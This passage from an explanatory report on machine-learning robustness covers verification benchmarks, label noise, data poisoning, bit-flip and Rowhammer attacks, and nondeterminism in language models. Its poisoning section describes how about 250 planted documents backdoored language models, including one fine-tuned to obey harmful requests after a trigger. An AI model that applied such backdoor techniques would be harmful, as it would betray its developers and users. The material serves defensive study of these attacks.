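At a radius of 2/255, the standard network's proved accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust. The wide network is certainly harder to verify, and ranking networks by proved accuracy alone confuses robustness with ease of verification.

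### Results from 2025 and 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of all 186 models on RobustBench, which covers four combinations of image dataset, norm and radius. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The robust accuracies, in per cent, were measured with AutoAttack, so they are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

| Pictures | Norm and radius | Models | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best model |
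| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 53.44 | 75.28 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.36 | 87.28 | 95.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 32.12 | 44.78 | 75.13 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 46.69 | 62.12 | 78.80 |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records, though current, don't show what a model built in 2026 could achieve. Robust accuracy rose steadily up to that point. The RobustBench documentation lists 59.53 per cent for a 2019 model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 16 points below the later record. Making models robust lowers their accuracy on clean pictures below that of the best ordinary networks.

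The record of 75.28 per cent and the proved 35.49 per cent from the previous table use the same pictures, norm and radius, but they can't be combined into one range because they belong to different networks. One was trained to resist attacks and the other to make its robustness provable. It isn't known how much of the 75.28 per cent is real robustness. That figure was measured under a good standard attack, and no one has proved a figure close to it.

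Each row also covers one norm and one radius. *Auto-ART* tests ten of the CIFAR-10 models in three norms and reports worst-case failures that testing in a single norm misses. This is expected, since developers train most of these models against changes measured in the leaderboard's norm.

The verification contest has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, count eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. The 2026 contest had 13 programs, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. In both years the best programs combined linear bounds with splitting and ran on graphics processors.

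In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the regular track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108, and the organisers penalised none of its answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write Vibecheck over two months.

These percentages describe the programs, not the robust accuracy of the networks, because designers pick the cases for difficulty and often remove the easy ones. α,β-CROWN was also tested on 60 cases drawn from the six networks in the table of proved accuracies, including many it had failed to settle before. It proved 27, found counterexamples for 11 and left 22 open. Network size is less of an obstacle than it was. Casadio and colleagues' networks had 30 hidden units, while in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an ImageNet network with 138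 million weights, though some of these properties let the attacker change only one pixel.

A program gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but a false proof is penalized only if another program produces a valid counterexample. On 200 CIFAR-10 cases with small transformer networks and an L∞ radius of 1/255, ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers had removed nearly all images for which a search finds a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound programs. The score doesn't show whether ACT's result is a real advance or a bug.

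### Small norms and real attackers

Critics object that few real attackers resemble the one in the formula. Someone who tampers with a road sign has no reason to keep the change invisible. The security firm McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed limit sign and got a Tesla to drive 50 miles per hour over the limit. Tape that turns white pixels black changes their brightness by up to 255 steps, far outside a radius of 8. Nick Frosst, a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can take the sign down.

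The ball also allows some changes that a physical attacker can't make. It lets the attacker set each of 3,072 values separately, which can't be done with tape, and a slight rotation or change of light can undo a carefully computed pattern. A roadside vandal usually knows less about the network than the attacker in the formula but can make much bigger changes.

Defenders reply that the ball is a test case and was never meant to represent a real attacker. They argue that everyone can agree on what it contains, which makes results comparable and proofs possible, and that a network that can't handle eight steps of brightness has plainly not learned to see signs as people do. They sometimes add that a network must resist small changes if it is to resist large ones, but that holds only if the larger set of changes contains the smaller one. Stickers covering 5 per cent of a sign don't include a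 faint change to every pixel, so a network could in principle resist every such sticker and still fail in the ball.

Robust risk can be defined without a norm, because the maximum can be taken over any set of permitted changes, such as all stickers of a given size or all small camera movements. Two of the 2026 benchmarks use sets of this kind. One uses a generative network to slant handwritten digits, and the best programs proved 64 of its 72 cases and found counterexamples for the other eight. The other moves or turns a camera in an indoor scene, and the best programs proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples for six. However, the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre. The benchmark also lets each pixel vary independently within its range of values over the movement, so the set includes pictures that no camera would take. A proof still covers the real movement, but a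 counterexample may be one of these impossible pictures.

The criticism is right about the limits of leaderboard scores. A robust accuracy of 75 per cent at a perturbation limit of 8/255 is evidence about training methods, but very weak evidence about how a model will handle tape on a road sign. Someone responsible for a car should list the changes a vandal could make and test the model against them directly. For realistic sets of changes, the result will mostly be an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a search can miss successful attacks.

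### Permitted changes to text

The set of small changes is hard to define for text because a word can't change by a small numerical amount, such as 0.01. A tester can count edited characters or words, but deleting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Allowing only synonyms from a fixed list avoids some of these cases but misses most of what people actually write.

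The text benchmark in the 2026 contest is meant to test changes that preserve a sentence's meaning. Its classifiers recognise, for example, whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. The designers generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it, then turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The permitted set is the smallest box that contains all the variants of a sentence. The best programs settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

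Those exact answers apply only to the box, which may not match the intended meaning. A counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, as Flinkow and colleagues observed about text in general. A proof is as rigorous as it is for pictures and covers every point in the box, but a rewording that the designers didn't generate may lie outside it.

Limiting attacks to small changes mostly serves no purpose for a language model that answers freely. Someone who wants a chatbot to give a forbidden answer has no original message to stay close to and can send any text that fits within the model's input limit. There is usually no single correct output either, so testers have to define which answers count as failures. A worst-case claim would have to cover all possible messages, which are far too many to search, so testers report how often a given set of attacks succeeds.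 That figure depends on the number of attempts as well as on the attacks. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 per cent.

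## Errors in training data, weights and hardware

A network can mislabel a clean picture because some of its training labels were wrong, a fault changed one of its stored weights, or a new chip rounds numbers differently. Such errors can happen by chance, or someone can choose them deliberately, which usually does far more damage for the same number of changes.

### Wrong labels

Label noise means wrong labels in the training data. It is random if every label has the same chance of being wrong, and systematic if the chance depends on the picture. An annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button produces roughly random noise, while one who often mistakes "80" signs for "30" signs produces systematic noise. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of systematic noise. The error rate depends on the correct class in asymmetric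 noise and varies from picture to picture in instance-dependent noise, for example because blurred pictures are harder to label.

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out when a program can still learn the right rule even though some labels are randomly wrong. They considered two classes, such as "stop" and "not stop", with each label flipped independently with probability η. This noise rate must be below one half, because at one half the labels contain no information.

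Suppose a rule is wrong on a share R of the pictures. It disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label right, which has probability (1 − η)R, or if the rule is right and the label wrong, which has probability η(1 − R). Adding the two gives

disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η)R

If η is 0.2, rules with true error rates of 5 and 10 per cent disagree with 23 and 26 per cent of the labels. The noise narrows the gap from 5 percentage points to 3, but the better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, so a program with enough examples can find it by counting disagreements.

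Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the modern definition of learning despite noise. An algorithm has to work for every correct rule in a given class, every distribution of pictures and every noise rate up to a known bound b below one half. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a rule whose error on *correctly* labelled pictures is below ε (here an error rate, not a radius). The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − 2b) and the size of the problem. If the class contains N rules, the algorithm can simply choose the rule with the fewest disagreements among m examples, where

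m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2b)²)

For a million rules, with ε and δ both 0.05, about 39,000 examples are enough if at most 20 per cent of the labels are wrong. If up to 40 per cent may be wrong, the number rises to about 350,000.

Learning algorithms can tolerate much less noise if an attacker controls it. In the malicious noise model, each example has a probability η of being controlled by an attacker, who can replace both the picture and the label. No algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is about 4.8 per cent for an ε of 5 per cent.

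Suppose that 19 out of 20 pictures show a sign that every candidate rule labels the same way, and one in 20 shows a sign that might be "stop" or "not stop". An attacker inserts on average one example in every 21, always the doubtful sign with the wrong label. The other 20 include on average one doubtful sign with the right label, so both labels are equally common however large the training set is. The program can therefore only guess, and if it settles on the wrong label it mislabels 5 per cent of all pictures. If it tosses a coin each time the doubtful sign appears, its error is 2.5 per cent whichever label is right. Earlier researchers had proved that randomising can at best halve the worst-case error in general. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives an algorithm that comes as close as desired to this limit with a feasible number of examples.

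An attacker who can change only the labels, and only on examples picked at random, is much weaker. Diochnos shows that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels is then no harder than under random noise.

### Why a large network memorises errors

The formula for the number of examples offers little reassurance for a large network, because such a network can represent so many rules. A million weights of 32 bits each allow 2 to the power 32 million settings. With the same ε and δ and at most 20 per cent wrong labels, the formula gives about 49 billion pictures. That number is sufficient but not necessary, though with a realistic training set the network may be able to fit every wrong label.

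In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned all the random labels, but its accuracy on test pictures was 9.8 per cent, about the same as guessing.

They also proved that 2n + d weights are enough to fit any labels on n different inputs of d values each. First, d weights turn each input into a single number, which puts the inputs in order. Then n units, each with its own threshold and output weight, switch on one after another, so the first input activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on. Each unit's output weight can correct the result for the first input that activates it without changing the results for earlier inputs. For 40,000 pictures of 3,072 values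 each, this takes only 83,072 weights.

In ordinary training, networks tend to learn the patterns shared by many correctly labelled examples first and memorise individual wrong labels later. Hu and Ma trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of label noise, using either the usual training loss or one of several noise-resistant losses. The table gives the percentage accuracy on test pictures for the usual loss and for ANL-CE, one of the noise-resistant losses.

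| Noise in the training labels | Usual loss | Noise-resistant loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Random, 20 per cent | 74.8 | 89.9 |
| Random, 40 per cent | 58.1 | 87.0 |
| Random, 60 per cent | 38.8 | 81.2 |
| Random, 80 per cent | 19.2 | 60.4 |
| Asymmetric, 40 per cent | 73.6 | 77.9 |

Under random noise, the usual loss gives accuracies just below the share of correct labels (80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent). Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, derive much the same result for a simplified case in which a network memorises one noisy label for every possible picture. The noise-resistant loss can still do well when 80 per cent of labels are wrong because, with ten classes, the correct label is still the most common, at 20 per cent against about 9 per cent for each wrong label.

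Asymmetric noise looks milder in the table than it is, because its rates are not comparable with those for random noise. According to *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025), the standard procedure for CIFAR-10 changes labels in only five of the ten classes, for example from "truck" to "automobile". If Hu and Ma followed this procedure, their 40 per cent asymmetric noise makes 20 per cent of all labels wrong and should be compared with 20 per cent random noise. In that comparison, the usual loss does about equally well under both (74.8 with random noise, 73.6 with asymmetric), but the noise-resistant loss does far better with random noise (89.9 against 77.9). The noise-resistant loss therefore protects well against random errors but poorly against errors that consistently replace one class with another.

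Even when Feng and colleagues gave a correction method the exact probability of every kind of labelling error, the benefit didn't last. Accuracy rose at first, then fell to the level of training without correction as the network memorised the wrong labels. Reports that a training method is robust to label noise should therefore include the length of training as well as the noise rate.

### Poisoned training data

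Poisoning is a deliberate change to training data. Diochnos distinguishes it from noise because a poisoner chooses which examples to change, up to a limit, while noise affects examples at random. Suppose 800 of 40,000 training pictures show stop signs. Random errors in 2 per cent of the labels would change 800 labels, only about 16 of them on stop signs. A poisoner who changed the same number of labels could relabel every stop sign as "yield", and the network would not learn to recognise stop signs.

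That attack would be easy to notice, because the network would fail on stop signs in any test with correct labels. A backdoor is harder to find. It is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a yellow square on a sign or a certain phrase in a text, so tests on ordinary data do not detect it. In information security, a backdoor counts as a violation of integrity, as *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains.

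Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Because larger language models train on more text, a fixed percentage would mean more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise.

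The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

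A claim of robustness to "up to 0.1 per cent poisoned data" thus becomes far more demanding as the training set grows, so it is better to state the claim for a fixed number of poisoned documents. The experiments used simple backdoors, and even the largest model was small by current standards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

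The tiny share of poisoned text is consistent with the theory of malicious noise, in which an attacker needs nearly 5 per cent of the examples to force an error of 5 per cent. That theory averages the error over ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger. A backdoored model can therefore have a very low error by this measure and still do what the attacker wants whenever the trigger appears.

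### One changed bit

Computers store weights as bits, and a fault in a memory chip can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit changes. As *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) sets out, the usual 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. For ordinary numbers, the value is

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5 equals 2⁻¹, so its exponent field contains 126, or 01111110 in binary. Changing the top bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷. Many networks use 8-bit whole numbers instead, in which the top bit counts as −128. The number 5 is 00000101, and changing its top bit gives −128 + 5 = −123.

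| Stored value | Bit that flips | New value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit 0.5 | Lowest fraction bit | About 0.50000006 |
| 32-bit 0.5 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| 32-bit 0.5 | Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| 32-bit 0.5 | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit 5 | Lowest bit | 4 |
| 8-bit 5 | Top bit (sign) | −123 |

Most flips are harmless because most bits barely affect the value. In a 32-bit weight, 23 bits belong to the fraction, and flipping even the largest of them changes the weight by at most half. The network then adds the weight's contribution to hundreds or thousands of others. Only one bit is the top exponent bit, but flipping it can produce a weight of about 10³⁸, which dominates every sum it enters and can make the network give the same answer for every picture. The effect of a corrupted weight also depends on the number it multiplies. There is no effect when that number is zero,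 as it is after a ReLU unit that is off, and a large effect when the number is unusually large.

### Fault injection

To measure robustness to such faults, testers inject them on purpose:

1. Measure the network's performance with intact weights.
2. Flip randomly chosen bits in a copy of the weights, at a fixed rate.
3. Run the test data again and record the performance.
4. Restore the weights and repeat with other bits.

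The average over the trials can hide severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which three bits in every 10,000 flipped. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but in 26 (5.2 per cent) it rose above 100, the threshold for a catastrophic failure, and in the worst it reached 6,442. A tester who ran only 20 such trials would have a 34 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophic failure. The researchers also found single bits that could cause such a failure on their own.

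An attacker would look for those bits. *BitFlipScope* (2025) reviews attacks on 11 network designs that needed only 2 to 24 chosen flips. Two flips reduced the accuracy of MobileNet V2, a small image network, by more than 75 per cent, while attacking a ResNet took more than 20. Three flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of the language model LLaMA 3 8B from 67.3 per cent to zero. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single chosen flip pushed Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models below the accuracy of random guessing, with both 8-bit and 16-bit weights. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a program that checks only for abnormally large weights would miss it.

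Accuracy is also a coarse measure of the damage. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) scores each bit by how far the model's output probabilities shift on average when that bit flips, so a fall in confidence from 90 to 60 per cent counts even if the answer stays the same. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) looks at which inputs a flip affects, and concludes that the drop in accuracy does not fully describe the flip's effects.

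### Memory faults on graphics processors

Most large networks run on graphics processors, and until recently it was unclear whether an attacker could flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips that lets a program disturb stored bits by accessing neighbouring rows of memory very rapidly. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips on a separate card, an NVIDIA A6000, and found eight in the four sections of memory they tested. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, which would turn 0.5 into 32,768, for example, cut the accuracy of five well-known image networks by 56 to 80 per cent.

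The result requires the attacker to run programs on the same card as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers share one, and error correction to be off. Error correction stores extra bits to detect and repair memory faults, but on this type of card it reduces the usable memory and can slow the work. Lin and colleagues left attacks on cards with error correction to later research.

### Rounding and new hardware

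Developers often round a network's weights to fewer bits so that it runs faster or fits on a smaller chip. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, unlike a flipped bit, which can change one weight enormously. If weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to 8-bit multiples of a fixed step, the step is about 0.008 and no weight moves by more than 0.004. Suppose a margin is the sum of 10,000 such weights, each multiplied by an input of 1. If all the rounding errors had the same sign, the margin could move by 39. If they behave like independent random errors, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.23. Pictures with a large margin then keep their labels, but those with a margin near zero may not.

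A new chip can change results even without fewer bits, because the order of additions matters when a computer rounds. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Processors that split a long sum in different ways can therefore produce slightly different scores from identical weights. (The same effect can make one machine's results vary from run to run.)

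In the draft third part of their series, ISO/IEC warn that changing the numerical accuracy or the underlying technology at deployment can affect robustness. They recommend, but do not require, that developers use statistical methods to check that the network still meets its earlier thresholds. Anyone who does this assessment must consider the changed arithmetic of each operation and any reordering of calculations, where these apply.

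This check is much easier than searching for the worst bit flip. The developer knows exactly which rounded network will go into the car, so the domain contains only one setting, and running that network on the test data measures its accuracy directly.

### What carries over to changed inputs

Resistance to label noise is a poor guide to resistance to attacks on inputs, since networks trained on correct labels can also fail under tiny perturbations. Memorised errors do, however, reduce robustness near the mislabelled pictures. Suppose two photographs of the same "30" sign are a distance r apart, and one was labelled "80" in training. A network that memorised this error but labels the other photograph correctly has to change its output somewhere between them, so it can't be robust at radius r around the correctly labelled photograph.

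A backdoor's trigger is a change to the input. A proof that no sticker covering up to 5 per cent of a stop sign changes its label would therefore also rule out every backdoor triggered by such a sticker, at least for the pictures the proof covers. Testing random stickers wouldn't rule out these backdoors, and neither would a proof that covers only faint changes to pixel values. Keeping poisoned data out of training doesn't protect a network against an attacker who searches for a harmful sticker after training.

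Memory faults are almost independent of the input. Error correction restores the original weights, so the network has the same weaknesses to noise and attacks as before. A robustness certificate for an image applies only to the weights that the verifier analysed. One flipped bit in the right place can change the answer for every image, even in a network that gives all images the same answer.

Rounding a network's weights can shrink the margin, the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary, without changing the predicted label. Accuracy on clean pictures may then stay the same, so developers have to repeat attacks and robustness proofs on the rounded network. If the network also rounds the values passed between its layers, gradient masking can make it look more robust than it was before rounding.

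## Consistency across repeated runs and equivalent inputs

Consistency means that a system's outputs agree when it is run repeatedly on the same input or given different inputs that mean the same thing. It matters mainly for language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It also matters for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, such as changing a flight booking.

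Suppose the car also has an assistant that answers the driver's questions about the road. Its answers can be inconsistent in three ways:

- Repeat consistency fails if the driver asks "What is the speed limit here?" twice and gets the answers 30 and 80.
- Paraphrase consistency fails if that question gets the answer 30 and "How fast may I drive here?" gets 80. Equivalent inputs can also differ in the order of the options or the format of a date.
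- Logical consistency fails if the assistant answers yes to both "Is the limit above 50?" and "Is the limit below 50?".

A passenger could notice all three failures without knowing the speed limit. The formal definitions of stability compare inputs that are numerically close, but two equivalent questions may share very few words. "Consistent" also has other uses. EU law requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently, and statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges to the true value as the amount of data grows.

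### Why the same input gets different answers

A language model computes a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the program then makes a weighted random choice, and a setting called the temperature controls how random it is. With scores sᵢ and temperature T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

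If the token "30" scores 2, "80" scores 1 and no other token is possible, the probability of "30" is 73 per cent at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 99.995 per cent at 0.1. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the token with the highest score, which researchers call greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding often gives different text when the same prompt is repeated, though it should give the same text every time. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five language models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have removed all randomness. Accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between runs, and no model had repeatable accuracy on every task.

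The remaining variation comes from rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes changes in that order to parallel threads on the graphics processor. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes the role of parallel threads. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave identical results, although the multiplication involves many parallel calculations.

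According to Thinking Machines, repeated runs differ mainly because the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, varies. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program may split one sum among several cores, which changes the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between users.

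The model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when it was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Tiny rounding differences can change which token a model picks when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75 and 43.91 per cent in one run, but 46.64 and 46.65 per cent in another. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the texts can then diverge widely. Reasoning models have many more opportunities to diverge because they write out long working before they answer.

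Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 settings, in percentage points, for two of the models on two mathematics tests.

| Model | Test | 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) | 32-bit arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 0 |
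| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and a few changed answers move the score a lot. If someone runs two models once each on such a test, the difference in their scores may come from different batch sizes.

### Which variation developers can remove

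| Source of variation | Remedy | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice of tokens | A temperature of zero | Not every model lets the user set it |
| Batch size | The same order of additions for every batch | Slower answers |
| Type of processor | 32-bit arithmetic, or a fixed order of additions on every processor | More computation |
| Versions of drivers and software libraries | Keep the same versions | No updates |
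| Unnoticed changes in the input | Record the complete input and hold it fixed | The tester has to know where to look |
| Live websites that an agent visits | Saved copies | The test no longer covers the live web |

Thinking Machines generated 1,000 identical texts about Feynman by using operations whose results don't depend on the batch size. In a speed test on a smaller model, these operations increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes similar work on SGLang, a program for running language models, and reports that two training runs of an eight-billion-parameter model produced identical training curves.

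Getting identical results from different processors is harder. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, so rounding differences rarely change a token. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested LayerCast on seven matrix multiplications and three types of NVIDIA processor. None of the seven gave identical results on all three types, though the differences were at most about five millionths of the output's scale. Their own method sets the order of additions based only on the shapes of the matrices. It gave identical results in all seven cases and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It covers the linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic, but other parts of the model could still give different results on different processors.

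Cooper and colleagues also found a source of variation unrelated to arithmetic. One model's standard template inserts the current date into every prompt, so tests that ran past midnight used different inputs. As a result, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts seemed to give different outputs on different processors, but none would have with a fixed date. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also names driver versions and library updates as causes.

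Removing numerical variation can make a training run repeatable, as in LMSYS's experiment, but only if the random choices in training also stay the same. Retraining a network from different random starting weights produces a different network, which may give different outputs for the same inputs. Ben Braiek and Khomh treat reproducibility as an indicator of robustness and cite work that retrained a model several times with different random seeds. Large differences between the retrained models on stress tests suggest a problem with the whole training process, even if each model always gives the same output for the same input.

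### Counting agreements

Suppose ten runs of the car's assistant give the answer 30 eight times and 80 twice. Comparing each run with the nine others gives 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. Each of the eight runs agrees with seven others, which makes 56 pairs, and each of the two agrees with one other, which makes 2. The runs therefore agree in 58 of 90 pairs, or 64 per cent. If answer i occurs nᵢ times in n runs, the formula is

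agreement = Σᵢ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The share of pairs of runs that give the same answer estimates the chance that two new runs would agree. If eight of ten runs give the same answer, the share of the most common answer is 80 per cent. That figure is easier to compute but ignores whether the other two runs agree with each other.

Atil and colleagues use a stricter measure, the total agreement rate, which is the share of questions on which all N runs agree. The speed limit question would count as a failure. The rate falls as N grows. If each run independently gives the usual answer with 95 per cent probability, two runs agree about 90 per cent of the time, but ten runs all agree only about 60 per cent. Total agreement rates can therefore be compared only when they are based on the same number of runs.

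The tester also has to decide what counts as the same output. Atil and colleagues compute one rate for the raw text and another for the answer extracted from it, because "The answer is B" and "B is correct" give the same answer in different words. In the Feynman experiment, the most common text appeared 78 times, so two randomly chosen texts were identical less than 8 per cent of the time. But their wording of the birthplace matched 98 per cent of the time, and even the different wordings were compatible, since Queens is part of New York City.

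A stable average can hide changes in individual answers. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. The success rate was close to 96 per cent each time, but the number of valid test cases stayed the same for only 33 of the requirements.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its runs are independent, two formulas describe k attempts:

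at least one success (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

success every time (pass^k) = pᵏ

For p = 0.9 and k = 8, at least one success is almost certain, but the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. A programmer who can test eight proposed solutions needs only one that works, but an airline whose agent handles the same kind of refund eight times needs it to succeed every time.

Average accuracy alone doesn't determine the chance of repeated success. Both agents in the next table have an accuracy of 90 per cent.

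| Agent | At least one success in 8 | Success in all 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task | Over 99.99 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Always succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and never on the rest | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |

For independent runs, 43 per cent is the lowest possible figure at this accuracy, because any difference in difficulty between tasks raises the average of p⁸. The agent that always fails on the same tasks is also easier to manage, since its operator can find those tasks and give them to a person.

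### Testing without correct answers

In metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, the tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, then compares the two outputs. For example, adding a web link to a message shouldn't change whether it is classified as friendly or hostile, and the tester can check this without knowing which label is correct. Such tests therefore work on unlabelled data, as ISO points out in the draft third part of the robustness series.

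Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the idea to language programs with a method called CheckList. One of their tests used unlabelled tweets to airlines and programs that classify a text as positive, negative or neutral:

1. Run the program on each tweet and record the label.
2. Swap one character with its neighbour, so that "thanks" becomes "thakns", or add a random link or user name.
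3. Run the program again.
4. Count the share of tweets whose label changed.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the failure rates in per cent.

| Change | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typo | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Added link or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
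| Different place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

These programs are long out of date, but the method is still in use, since the letter-swapping test in the ISO draft comes from CheckList. CheckList also includes tests in which the output may move in only one direction. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not raise a tweet's sentiment score, but Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6 per cent of cases.

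If the correct label is the same before and after the change, at least one of two different labels must be wrong. Amazon's 24.8 per cent therefore means that at least 12.4 per cent of its labels were wrong, counting both versions of each tweet. Labels that stay the same may still both be wrong. Microsoft's service changed its label for only 5.6 per cent of typos, but it misclassified every test sentence like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

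The method also depends on the change preserving the text's meaning. Swapping two letters turns "unclear" into "nuclear", so someone should read a sample of the altered texts before treating a different output as the model's error.

### Answers that have to fit together

Ribeiro and colleagues tested logical consistency with versions of BERT and RoBERTa that judge whether two questions ask the same thing. The order of the questions shouldn't matter, but swapping them changed BERT's verdict in 4.4 per cent of cases and RoBERTa's in 2.2 per cent. They also tested implications. If question A means the same as B and the same as C, then B must mean the same as C. BERT failed 9.7 per cent of these tests and RoBERTa 8.5 per cent, although both were about 91 per cent accurate on ordinary test data. Each failure on the implication tests means that at least one of the three verdicts is wrong, but not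 which one.

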